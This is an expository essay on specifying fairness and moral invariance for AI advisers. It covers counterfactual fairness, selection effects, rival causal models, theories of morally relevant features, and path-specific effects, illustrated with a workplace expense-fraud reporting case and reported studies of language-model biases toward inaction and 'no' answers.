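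When *Z* is a protected attribute such as sex, the condition *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* is called demographic parity, which means that each piece of advice goes to the same share of women as of men. The condition *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* given *T* is called equalized odds, and it requires equal shares only among people with the same label.

Choosing the wrong condition can reverse the result of a check. Suppose lawyers read the reports in the expense-claims case and label them, recommending the anonymous channel exactly when a report describes a high risk. The text causes the label, there is no selection, and nothing influences both sex and the label, so an invariant adviser must satisfy *f*(*X*) ⊥ *A*. Our adviser sends 40% of women and 20% of men to the anonymous channel, so it correctly fails. An analyst who thought the label caused the text would instead compare women and men with the same label, and would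 pass the adviser because it always agrees with the lawyers and so shows no difference within each label.

Passing the right check proves little, however. Fawkes and Evans show that no set of independences limits the share of people whose outcome would change, even when there are only two possible outcomes. Knowing the actual percentages can limit that share, as in the survey example, but knowing only that they are equal cannot. Fawkes and Evans also show that among causal models with discrete variables that satisfy these independences, the invariant ones have measure zero, which roughly means that a model picked at random would almost never be invariant. Veitch and colleagues add that an omitted common cause of *Z* and the text can make an adviser look independent of *Z* when it isn't. Still, enforcing the right condition worked well in their experiments on text.

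### Who gets into the data

A causal model with the right arrows can still give the wrong counterfactuals if the data come from a selected group. Most causal models of fairness assume that background factors have the same distribution in every group. Random assignment makes this true in a randomised trial, and statisticians call the resulting property ignorability. Fawkes and colleagues object that ignorability is implausible for people who applied to law school. It would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, they would all have gone to college and taken the admission test, with results indistinguishable from those of the women who did apply. In the 1950s, many of these men would never have got to college if they had been born female.

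The same problem arises with people who consult a chatbot. Suppose everyone at high risk asks for advice but only half of those at low risk do. Of all men, 20% are high-risk askers and 40% are low-risk askers, so a third of male askers are at high risk. Of all women, 40% are high-risk askers and 30% are low-risk askers, so 57% of female askers are at high risk. An analyst who has only the conversations, and who correctly assumes that risk is high below some threshold of *U*, would put the threshold at 0.33 for men and 0.57 for women, instead of 0.2 and 0.4. The analyst would then calculate a 36% probability that a low-risk man's advice would change, when the true probability is 25%, and a 42% probability for a high-risk woman, when the true probability is 50%.

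Fawkes and colleagues devised a check that can detect some of these failures. If women are half the population but only a third of a dataset, a woman is half as likely as a man to be in it. Ignorability then requires that women of every description be half as likely to be in the dataset as they would have been as men. Since no probability exceeds 1, no group of women can have more than a 50% chance of being in it. In Adult, a collection of US census records often used to test fairness methods, the limit is about 48%. But every woman in the census who met some simple conditions, such as working more than zero hours, was certain to be in the dataset. Therefore, no causal model of the usual type can give the right counterfactuals for sex in Adult. A dataset that stays within the limit may still violate ignorability.

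Their other worry is that such models can treat people unfairly. For example, a law school applicant might have a disability that halves the time available for study. Anyone who applies despite this is probably exceptional, but a model that assumes ignorability would treat a typical applicant with the disability like a typical applicant without it. Silva (2024), who was one of Kusner's co-authors, disagrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that counterfactual fairness has this result. He compares two applicants with the same score, only one of whom has the disability. If the disability never raises a score, the applicant who has it would have scored at least as well without it. A predictor that adds up each person's scores with and without the disability, using positive weights, will therefore rank that applicant at least as high as the other.

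Both points can be right. Silva's argument guarantees the order of two people with equal scores, but it doesn't determine how much credit the disabled applicant should get, and selection distorts that amount.

### Is counterfactual fairness just equal shares?

If data cannot settle the causal model, one option is to do without one. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that little would be lost. They offer a proof that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. They also prove that a predictor that satisfies demographic parity can be turned into a counterfactually fair one.

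The modeler declares the predictor's output to be a background factor and defines a new predictor that repeats it. The output has the same distribution for women and men, so it is independent of sex, as Rosenblatt and Witter require of a background factor. Intervening on sex doesn't change background factors, so the new predictor's output stays the same.

Declaring the advice a background factor would also certify the earlier adviser that gives opposite advice to women and men who write in the same style. That adviser satisfies demographic parity, so it would count as counterfactually fair, even though changing any asker's sex would still reverse the advice. Rosenblatt and Witter say openly that they are building a causal model of their choice, so their theorem is correct but much weaker than their title suggests. An auditor who may choose the causal model after seeing the adviser can pass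 any adviser that satisfies demographic parity.

Silva's counterexample keeps the causal model fixed. Adapted to advice, it concerns an adviser that judges how thorough a report is by comparing its length with other reports by people of the same sex. The score is the report's length minus the average for that sex, divided by the standard deviation for that sex. If lengths follow a normal distribution, women's and men's scores have the same distribution, so the adviser satisfies demographic parity. If a woman with a score of 1 had been a man, her score would have been ρ on average, with a variance of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the length each person would write as a woman and as a man. Her score would still have been 1 if ρ is 1, but it would have been independent of her actual score if ρ is 0. Nobody writes both reports, so we can't estimate ρ from data. Demographic parity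 therefore implies counterfactual fairness here only if we assume that ρ is 1.

The claim that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity is easier to defend, but Silva shows that it also needs assumptions. Suppose the protected feature is the asker's religion. The country where the asker lives influences both their religion and the law that protects people who report fraud. An adviser that uses the law may be counterfactually fair, because changing someone's religion does not change the law, and yet recommend the anonymous channel to different shares of each religion. Fawkes and colleagues show that, when ignorability holds in the general population, all truly counterfactually fair predictors satisfy demographic parity in the selected data if and only if ignorability also holds in that data.

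Unequal shares can show that an adviser is unfair if nothing influences both the protected feature and the rest of the model. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) applies this to well-known figures in which the university accepted a smaller share of women than of men. The overall difference arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappears within individual departments. If sex and the rest of the model had no common causes, the unequal shares would be enough to reject counterfactual fairness, but they would not show whether sex affected the decision directly or through the choice of department.

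### When several causal models are plausible

Experts may draw different causal arrows for the same firm. Suppose one thinks that managers retaliate more against women, while another thinks that they retaliate more in the sales office, where most of the women work. Either theory could explain the survey. If the sales-office theory is right, changing an asker's sex without moving them to another office wouldn't change their risk, so the adviser is counterfactually fair, but if the other theory is right, the adviser is not.

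Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible causal graphs, too many to check by hand. Valério and colleagues run an algorithm that looks for graphs that fit the data, repeat this on many random resamples, and audit the program under every graph they find. The user can rule out some arrows in advance. In a test on artificial data, they first required only that the protected feature come before the other two variables. Under that assumption, 58% of one classifier's negative decisions would have been positive had the protected feature been different, with a range of 50% to 67% across graphs. When they instead forbade an arrow from the protected feature to one of those variables, the figure was 0.4%, with a range of 0% to 7%. These ranges do not overlap, so a narrow range shows that the graphs allowed by the user's assumptions give similar results, but it is little evidence that those assumptions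 are true.

Russell and colleagues train a predictor to satisfy several models at once. For each person in the training data, they calculate what the input would have been under every candidate model, and then minimise

average error + *k* × average of Σⱼ max(0, |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*ⱼ)| − ε).

Here *x* is the actual input, *x*ⱼ is its counterfactual version under model *j*, ε is the tolerance and *k* sets the weight of fairness relative to accuracy. Differences smaller than ε add no penalty. Under the sales-office theory, a change of sex would not change *R*, so an adviser that uses only *R* gets no added penalty. The theory that managers target women adds one, and with a large *k* it would push the adviser to ignore the risk of retaliation. A mistaken expert could thus make the advice worse for everyone at risk. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, raised the more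 basic problem of where the list of candidate models would come from.

A more cautious approach is to use only information that the protected feature cannot have affected. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) give an algorithm that sorts variables by whether the protected feature affects them in all, some or none of the graphs consistent with the data. A predictor that uses only variables that it affects in none of these graphs is counterfactually fair whichever graph is right. They also show that if nothing in the graph causes the protected feature, which is plausible for sex at birth, analysts can do as well as if they knew the full graph. But they assume no selection and no hidden common causes. Since the two experts disagree about whether sex affects *R*, the cautious adviser would also have to ignore *R*.

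Experts could also vote on each arrow, but a majority can produce a loop even when no individual expert does. Suppose three experts disagree about how the asker's dislike of the colleague, the evidence the asker has gathered and the risk of retaliation affect one another:

- Dislike leads to gathering evidence, which leads to retaliation.
- Gathering evidence leads to retaliation, which leads to dislike.
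- Retaliation leads to dislike, which leads to gathering evidence.

The arrows from dislike to evidence, from evidence to retaliation, and from retaliation to dislike each get two votes out of three, so dislike would cause itself. Zennaro and Ivanovska avoid this in *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) by considering the arrows in order, starting with those closest to the prediction, and leaving out any that would complete a loop. They then remove the protected features and everything those features affect. The result is fair according to the combined graph, but the majority may have voted down a real causal link.

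Chikahara's method imposes a weaker condition, so it requires less causal knowledge. It groups variables into clusters, finds the causal structures among clusters that fit the data, and penalises the largest unfairness under any of them. It equalises the shares of outcomes across values of the protected feature when an intervention sets everyone's protected feature and any features that decisions may legitimately use. This condition doesn't cover what would have happened to a particular person, so the method could pass the adviser that gives opposite advice to formal women and formal men.

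Another approach is to give the candidate graphs different weights. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) does this for the related problem of finding an action that would change a person's outcome, so the action need not succeed under every graph. In the firm, someone who gives 70% weight to the theory that managers target women and 30% to the sales-office theory would expect a change of sex to alter the advice for 0.7 × 20% = 14% of people. A worst-case rule would use 20%. The survey percentages fit both theories, so the weights have to come from other knowledge of the firm, such as what happened to men in the sales office who complained.

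## Deciding which features are morally irrelevant

A specification can require counterfactual invariance to any feature *Z*, including one that advice ought to depend on, such as whether the asker saw the altered receipts or only heard about them. Ten features give 1,024 possible lists of features to ignore, and each list yields a clear requirement. Records of past advice can't be used to choose among the lists, because they show only which features advisers have responded to, and those may include the asker's sex.

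Researchers often decide which features are irrelevant from their own sense of what matters. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) count a user's identity, emotional tone, small talk and preferred moral view as irrelevant, along with the order of the considerations and the number of messages that convey them. They simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with four models. Reversing the order changed between 13% and 22% of judgements, depending on the model, even with random sampling set as low as the researchers could make it. Hardly anyone would defend letting order change a judgement, but treating emotional tone as irrelevant is more questionable, because a user who sounds frightened may have good reason to fear retaliation.

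### Universalizability

Moral philosophy offers a minimum that most theories accept. R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century British philosopher, argued that moral judgements are universalizable. Someone who judges that Anna ought to report her colleague must make the same judgement about anyone else whose situation has the same general properties, meaning properties that one can describe without naming an individual. As a formula,

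*f*(*x*) = *f*(π(*x*))

for every report *x* and every π that puts different individuals in the same roles while keeping all the general properties.

This makes bare identity (the fact that the asker is Anna and not someone exactly like her) irrelevant, and it stops people from exempting themselves from a rule simply because of who they are. But it doesn't rule out "I'm an exception because I have worked here for eleven years", since that is a general property. Jonathan Dancy points out in *Moral Particularism*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that people can always find such a difference between their own act and a plain duty.

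A rule that men should report padded claims and women should keep quiet also passes, because it names no individual. Hare also tested such rules by considering whether the people who hold them would still accept them in the other person's position. Most men who favour this rule would not accept it if they were women. Hare admitted that a fanatic might pass this test, such as a Nazi who sincerely agrees that he should die if he turns out to be Jewish. Excluding sex or ethnicity therefore requires a moral premise beyond universalizability.

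### A list of what does count

Bernard Gert, an American philosopher, listed the morally relevant features rather than the irrelevant ones. Hallgarth (2003) writes in *Bernard Gert's Theory of Moral Rules and American Professional Military Ethics* that Gert wanted to describe the moral system that people already use implicitly, much as they use the grammar of their language. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Common Morality* describes his two-step procedure for deciding whether someone may break a moral rule. The first step is to answer ten questions about the morally relevant facts. The second is to compare what would happen if everyone knew that this kind of violation was allowed with what would happen if everyone knew that it wasn't.

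Gert's ten questions include which rule the act would break, what harms it would cause or prevent, what the people affected want and believe, whether there is a better alternative, whether the agent breaks the rule intentionally or only knowingly, and whether the situation is an emergency. If the employee's contract requires staff to report fraud, keeping quiet would break Gert's rule that people should do their duty, so the employee would need a justification. The risk of retaliation can be part of that justification. McMaster University's *Bernard Gert, Common Morality Part II, The Moral Theory* explains that, in Gert's view, any harm the agent would suffer by following a rule is relevant to whether breaking it is justified. None of the questions is about the colleague's ethnicity.

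A list like this protects everything it leaves out. If *q*(*c*) stands for the ten answers about case *c*, the requirement is that

advice on *c* = advice on *c′* whenever *q*(*c*) = *q*(*c′*).

This approach excludes even features that nobody would think to forbid, such as the asker's star sign. But broad questions make many features relevant again. The colleague's religion may affect what he wants and believes, and the asker's sex may affect how much harm she would suffer. The questions also concern whether breaking a rule is justified, while much practical advice is about how to do something permissible, such as which channel to use for a complaint.

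### Favouring one's own

Kinship is harder to classify than ethnicity. Suppose the colleague is the asker's brother. William Godwin, an early utilitarian, argued that if you could save only one person from a fire, you should save a great benefactor of humanity over a servant, even if the servant were your mother. Bernard Williams, by contrast, imagined a man who can rescue only one of two people, one of whom is his wife, and thought the man should not even stop to ask whether morality permits him to choose her.

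Universalizability cannot settle this dispute, because a defender of partiality can say that everyone may favour their own family. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy describes someone who tells the truth to friends and lies to strangers. This person is consistent with the principle "don't lie to your friends", but it isn't obvious that this principle is impartial enough to be a moral one.

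Kinship is a relation between two people, so changing either person's own attributes will not test whether advice depends on it. Advice also involves two kinds of impartiality, the adviser's toward askers and the asker's toward the people in their own lives. An adviser can treat all askers alike and still tell each of them that they may warn a brother before reporting him. Requiring impartiality between askers therefore does not settle whether askers should be impartial.

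### Seven features under five theories

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote instructions that make a language model answer as a follower of one of five moral theories:

- Utilitarianism recommends whatever produces the most well-being and the least suffering, counting everyone equally.
- Kantian ethics rejects acts whose underlying rule one could not will for everyone, and acts that treat a person merely as a means.
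- Virtue ethics asks what someone with courage, justice and practical wisdom would do.
- Care ethics starts from actual relationships and gives priority to the needs of those who are vulnerable or dependent.
- Contractualism looks for the act that one could justify to everyone affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

The verdicts below are those of standard versions of these theories. "No" means the feature doesn't count in itself when the rest of the case stays fixed, although it may still matter through its effects. "Disputed" means followers of the theory disagree, or the theory gives no general answer.

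| Feature | Utilitarian | Kantian | Virtue | Care | Contractualist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colleague's ethnicity | No | No | No | No | No |
| Whether the colleague is the asker's brother | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Whether harm comes from acting or from failing to act | No | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Whether the asker intends the harm or only foresees it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
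| How many people the decision affects | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Whether local custom tolerates padded claims | No | No | Disputed | No | No |
| Whether the question is "Should I report it?" or "Should I keep quiet?" | No | No | No | No | No |

Philosophers disagree about whether the number of people who can be saved is morally relevant. *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* (Doggett 2009) describes three people who will die without a medicine. Alan needs the whole supply, but the same supply would save both Bob and Christine. John Taurek argued that we are not obliged to save Bob and Christine just because there are two of them, since nobody suffers the sum of their losses. Frances Kamm and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon tried to show that we should save the two even if we don't add up losses in this way, but Doggett finds their arguments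 faulty.

Under four of the theories, custom does not itself help to make an act right or wrong, but it can still matter because of what it changes. For example, if everyone at the firm knows that managers overlook small amounts of padding, the colleague may not have deceived anybody. A moral relativist would say that custom itself helps to make an act right or wrong.

### Inaction and the word "no"

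Two rows of the table correspond to biases that researchers have measured in language models. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Thirteen of the dilemmas were moral, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group.

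In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. A similar pattern appeared in questions about helping others. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a job you hate but which helps many people. When the altruistic option meant carrying on as before, the models chose it 99.25% of the time on average, but when it required action, they chose it about half the time. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

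A second experiment, with 474 new participants, used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. It found the same preference for inaction, and most models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. A third experiment, with 491 participants, used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The gap between "yes" and "no" in that experiment averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models.

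The bias towards "no" is a mistake under every theory in the table. A model that answers "no" to both "Should I report it?" and "Should I keep quiet?" has rejected the only two options. Some philosophers believe in true dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, and they could also answer "no" to both questions, but they would do so because of the facts of the case rather than the phrasing.

Some people defend the preference for inaction. Suppose that in one version of the expense-claims case, the employee has not yet filed a report and asks whether to file it. In the other, the report will go out automatically tomorrow, and the employee asks whether to cancel it. If a model's answer is "no" both times, the colleague is reported only in the second version. A utilitarian would consider this inconsistent if a report has the same consequences in both versions. But someone who thinks causing harm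 needs a stronger justification than allowing it could also answer "no" both times, because filing would harm the colleague and cancelling would harm the firm.

This defence covers only part of what Cheung and colleagues found. Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not the action would break a moral rule. A moral theory against doing harm gives no reason to avoid harmless actions. Both biases also probably came from chatbot training, which counts against the idea that the models were following a moral theory. In a fourth experiment, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases strongly, while the version without that training did not.

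Lee and colleagues built 218 pairs of this kind from dilemmas on which their five simulated philosophers had taken opposite sides. They tested eight models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The share of pairs in which a model chose inaction both times ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. But Gemini also had the highest rate of choosing action both times, at 23% of pairs. A specification that penalised only inaction would therefore have missed much of Gemini's inconsistency.

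"Yes-or-no phrasing" also combines several features. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten recent models. On a scale where −1 means that a model always says "no", whichever course of action that supports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91. Huang traced −0.70 of this to the word "no" itself and −0.21 to the order in which the prompt listed the two answers. GPT-5.6-Luna scored close to zero, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it leaned by 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. An analyst who required advice to ignore "phrasing" and tested this only by reversing the question would have missed Luna's bias. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as renaming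 "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

### When relevance depends on the rest of the case

A feature that is irrelevant to one request may be relevant to another. Tennant and colleagues give the example of a promise to meet a friend for coffee. Normally you should keep it, but not if you learn on the way that your child has had a medical emergency. The example shows that new facts can change a verdict, but not that the promise has become irrelevant, since the emergency may outweigh it.

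Dancy makes the stronger claim, which he calls holism about reasons, that a reason in one case may be no reason, or even an opposing reason, in another. His example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is about belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue. Its looking red then gives you no reason at all to believe that it is red, not even an outweighed one.

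Friendship can work this way in the expense-claims case. For an ordinary employee, being the colleague's friend may be a reason to speak to him privately first, but for the firm's auditor it is a reason to pass the matter to someone else. A specification of the role of friendship based only on employees would lead to bad advice for the auditor.

Dancy's holism allows that some reasons may count the same way everywhere, but he denies that morality depends on having enough of them. Cullity (2018), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, defends a "weak particularism", on which some considerations change direction between contexts and others never do. On that view, a specification could protect some features everywhere and others only in certain contexts.

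### What a matched pair can show

Philosophers use matched pairs of cases to find out which features matter morally. James Rachels described two men who each set out to drown a young cousin for gain. One drowns the child, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself, even in medicine.

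Shelly Kagan rejected this kind of inference in *The additive fallacy* (1988). One of his objections, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, is that a different pair of cases can support the opposite conclusion. In a pair from Philippa Foot, rescuers are hurrying to save five people. In one case they leave a sixth person elsewhere to die, and in the other they can reach the five only by driving over someone on the road. Here killing seems much worse than letting die. If one pair could settle the matter for all cases, the earlier pair and Foot's would together prove that the difference between killing and letting die both matters and does not matter.

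Kagan also asked why the factors should add up instead of combining in some other way. Take an invented formula in which *d* is 1 for killing and 0 for letting die, and *m* is 1 if the agent wants the victim dead and 0 otherwise:

wrongness = 5 + 5*m* + 5*d*(1 − *m*).

In Rachels's pair, *m* is 1, so killing and letting die both score 10. In Foot's pair, *m* is 0, so killing scores 10 and letting die scores 5. Each pair correctly shows the effect of *d*, but only at its own value of *m*.

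The same caution applies to advice, because a feature that is irrelevant in one case may matter in another. Ethicists might agree that an ordinary employee should get the same advice about the 400 euros whether or not the colleague is a relative. They would still have to decide separately what to tell an auditor who is investigating a relative.

### Defending additive reasons

Matched pairs would be conclusive if reasons simply added up. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, writes this additive model as a formula. Each morally relevant factor *x*ᵢ is 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and each has a weight *w*ᵢ. One ought to act if and only if

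*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ > 0.

Adding a factor to a case changes the total by 2*w*ᵢ, whatever the other factors are. If the total stays the same in one matched pair, the factor's weight *w*ᵢ is zero and the factor is irrelevant in every case.

An unchanged verdict would not prove that kinship has no weight, because the verdict depends only on whether the total weight is above zero. Suppose firm evidence has a weight of 5 in favour of reporting a colleague, and kinship has a weight of −1, which is added if the colleague is the asker's brother and subtracted if he isn't. With firm evidence, the total is 4 if he is the asker's brother and 6 if he isn't. The verdict is "report it" in both cases, even though kinship counts against reporting.

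Additivists mainly reply to apparent counterexamples by saying either that the critic has picked out the wrong reason or that the reason is real but derives from a more basic one. Suppose the firm dismisses employees of one ethnic group for offences that it forgives in everyone else. The colleague's ethnicity then seems relevant to whether the asker should report him. An additivist can say that the unjust punishment counts against reporting wherever it occurs, and that ethnicity matters only because it helps to predict that punishment. Keeling accepts that such replies are not obviously ad hoc. They are also useful for a specification, which could then require advice to ignore ethnicity in itself in every case. But they depend on a correct list of basic reasons, and the critics dispute that there is one. Roger Crisp has suggested that the virtues could supply it, since an act's being generous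 or honest always counts in its favour. Dancy replies that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that this is no reason to do it.

Keeling's own objection needs only ordinary cases. Suppose the employee should confront the colleague only if the evidence is firm and the employee's job is secure. If just one of these holds, the total must not exceed zero, so *w*₁ − *w*₂ ≤ 0 and *w*₂ − *w*₁ ≤ 0. Equal positive weights satisfy both conditions. Now suppose the employee should use the anonymous channel if retaliation is likely or if the colleague approves the team's budget. Either factor alone must be enough, so *w*₁ − *w*₂ > 0 and *w*₂ − *w*₁ > 0, which is impossible. If a total of exactly zero also counts as enough, the second case becomes possible but the first becomes impossible. An engineer would give each decision its own threshold, but Keeling argues that no plausible modification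 of the model avoids the problem.

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, defends additivity about value by defining it in a way that is compatible with Kant's view that happiness makes things better if a person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. He argues that the difference between the two cases refutes only a naive version of additivity, which adds the value of "virtuous" to the value of "happy" and so counts their overlap twice. In his version, the value of "virtuous and happy" equals the value of "virtuous" plus the value of "if virtuous, then happy".

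This saves additivity, but it doesn't justify the general use of matched pairs. The second part of Brown's sum already refers to virtue, so we can't infer from its value what happiness contributes to a vicious person's life. Anyone who applies the result of one pair to other cases still has to argue that the context makes no difference.

### Making invariance conditional on context

A specification can allow for this by requiring invariance only in the contexts where the feature is irrelevant. Let *C* be the context, and let *Q* be the set of contexts in which the specification says that advice must ignore *Z*. The requirement becomes

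*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*)) for all *z* and *z′*, whenever *C* is in *Q*.

If *Q* contains every context, this is the original formula, and if *Q* is empty, it requires nothing. When *Z* is friendship with the colleague, even someone who thinks that friends deserve no special treatment should leave the auditor's context out of *Q*.

Conditional invariance could also settle part of the dispute about inaction. *Q* could contain only the contexts in which acting, as opposed to failing to act, would harm nobody and break no moral rule. People who think that doing harm is worse than allowing it could accept this requirement, since they don't object to harmless actions. The models that Cheung and colleagues tested might well fail even this weaker requirement, because they preferred inaction whether or not the action broke a rule.

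The formula works only if *Z* does not affect the context. If the firm never lets people audit their relatives, making the colleague the auditor's brother would also take the auditor off the case. One report would then come from a context in *Q* and the other from outside *Q*, and whoever writes the specification would have to decide which of the two counts.

Writing down *Q* is a bigger task. Five yes-or-no facts about the case produce 2⁵ = 32 contexts, and each can be in or out of *Q*, so a single protected feature has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible versions of *Q*. That is too many to compare, so developers need either general rules about context or labels for individual requests, as in the study by Demir and colleagues. Holists will doubt that any short set of rules is right. The adviser also has to infer the context from what the asker reports, and an asker who forgets to mention being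 the auditor may get advice meant for someone else.

### Protecting only what every credible theory calls irrelevant

Developers who don't want to choose between moral theories could protect a feature only if every credible theory counts it as irrelevant. If the correct theory is among the credible ones, this overlap rule never makes an adviser ignore something that matters in itself. Of the seven features in the table, the rule protects the colleague's ethnicity, bare identity, the phrasing of the question, and the order in which the asker lists the considerations. Although this list is short, the results on order and phrasing show that models still fail parts of it.

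The guarantee depends on which theories count as credible. Adding a theory can shorten the list of protected features but never lengthen it. Custom stays off the list if virtue ethicists who tie the virtues to a community's traditions are credible, or if relativists are. Ethnicity would drop off if the credible theories included one that tells people to put their own ethnic group first. Almost everyone would exclude that theory, but excluding it is a moral judgement, so the overlap rule still requires someone to make one. (Critics who doubt that ethnicity is a single thing that one can vary by itself would object even to the way the table states it.)

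The guarantee also covers only what a feature contributes in itself. In the firm that dismisses members of one ethnic group for offences it forgives in others, the unjust punishment could be morally relevant under all five theories. An adviser that ignored everything connected to ethnicity might then leave it out.

The rule doesn't restrict how an adviser uses the other five features in the table. It would allow an adviser to treat kinship as a reason to stay silent when the sum is 400 euros and as a reason to report when it is 410. Developers could extend the rule by requiring advice to respond to any feature that every credible theory counts as relevant, such as the strength of the evidence. That still wouldn't cover kinship, because the theories disagree about whether it is relevant.

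Requiring agreement on verdicts instead of features would leave even more undecided. Lee and colleagues had five simulated philosophers consider 657 difficult dilemmas, each in an action version and an inaction version. All five gave the same pair of answers in 256 dilemmas (39%), and at least two consistently took opposite sides in 218 (33%). These figures are only a rough guide to how often real philosophers would agree, because a single language model played all five roles and the dilemmas came from a set chosen for its ambiguity. Philosophers can also agree on a verdict but disagree about which features matter. A utilitarian might recommend reporting the colleague because it would deter fraud, while a Kantian might recommend it because nobody could will a rule of covering up for cheats.

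For a disputed feature such as kinship, a developer can take a side, let askers choose how much weight to give it, or have the adviser explain the disagreement. An employee whose brother padded the claims could learn from such an explanation that views differ on whether family loyalty should carry any weight. The explanation is honest, but Cheng and colleagues found that people who put such questions to a chatbot usually want a verdict.

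## Allowing some routes of influence and forbidding others

A feature that is morally irrelevant in itself can still change facts that an adviser should consider. At the firm in the expense-claims case, 20% of men and 40% of women face a high risk of retaliation, so an adviser that sends everyone at high risk to the anonymous channel violates counterfactual fairness. The simplest way to comply is to ignore the risk, but then the adviser would tell people to report openly even when the firm is likely to punish them.

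*Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (Beigang, 2020) gives a similar example. A transport department predicts people's accident rates from their driving ability, which a severe visual impairment reduces. Disability is a protected attribute, so the prediction violates counterfactual fairness, although it seems fair. Beigang proposes that a protected attribute may influence a prediction no more than it influences the outcome being predicted. Applying this to advice would require an independent standard for the right advice. The proposal also limits only the amount of influence, while the expense-claims case raises a question about its route. Sex may affect the advice there by changing the risk, but not merely because the report mentions that the asker is a woman.

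### Marking variables and paths

A path from *A* to *Y* is a chain of arrows from one to the other. This case has two, *A* → *R* → *Y* and the direct path *A* → *Y*. The adviser has only the report, so both paths go through its text. The path through *R* goes through what the asker writes about the danger, and the direct path goes through the words that reveal the asker's sex.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision exhibits unresolved discrimination if any path from the protected attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. If *R* is resolving, no such path reaches the decision of an adviser that uses only *R*.

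This approach treats every path as suspect until someone justifies it. Kilbertus and colleagues contrast it with a "benevolent" viewpoint, which permits every path except those through variables on a forbidden list. Forgetting to mark a legitimate mediator as resolving makes the adviser ignore relevant facts under the first approach, whereas leaving a harmful variable off the forbidden list makes it biased under the second. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that even when everyone agrees on the resolving variables, observed data cannot in general show whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination.

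Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, judge paths instead of variables. They define discrimination as an effect of the sensitive feature along "disallowed" paths, and train models to keep the average size of that effect within chosen limits. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, turn the idea into a requirement about individuals. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person's sensitive attribute been different along the unfair paths only. If the path through *R* is admissible and the direct path is not, advice must satisfy

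P(*Y*(*a*, *R*(*a*)) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Y*(*a′*, *R*(*a*)) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every piece of advice *y* and every value *a′*. Here *R*(*a*) is the risk that the asker runs given their actual sex. *Y*(*a′*, *R*(*a*)) is the advice they would get if the report gave the other sex but the same risk. The adviser that uses only *R* violates counterfactual fairness but satisfies this formula. If the specification forbids both paths, *R*(*a*) on the right becomes *R*(*a′*), and the requirement is counterfactual fairness again, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes for any number of paths.

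### Calculating direct and indirect effects

Now suppose the adviser also sends one in ten of the women at low risk, picked at random, to the anonymous channel. These women wrote that their jobs are secure, so their sex is the only reason the adviser treats them differently from men at low risk. To measure how much of the gap between women and men comes from each path, we need to know what the adviser would do for each combination of stated sex and risk. The table shows the share of askers it would send to the anonymous channel in each case.

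| Sex stated in the report | With the risks men run | With the risks women run |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 20% | 40% |
| Woman | 28% | 46% |

The adviser sends all men at high risk, and no other men, to the anonymous channel, so the top row repeats the shares at high risk. If everyone's report said "woman" but everyone had men's risks, the adviser would send the 20% at high risk and a tenth of the other 80%, or 28% in total. With women's risks, it would send the 40% at high risk and a tenth of the other 60%, or 46%.

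Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the standard definitions. Taking men as the baseline:

- The total effect changes both the stated sex and the risk. It is 46 − 20 = 26 percentage points.
- The natural direct effect changes the stated sex and leaves each person's risk as it would be for a man. It is 28 − 20 = 8 points.
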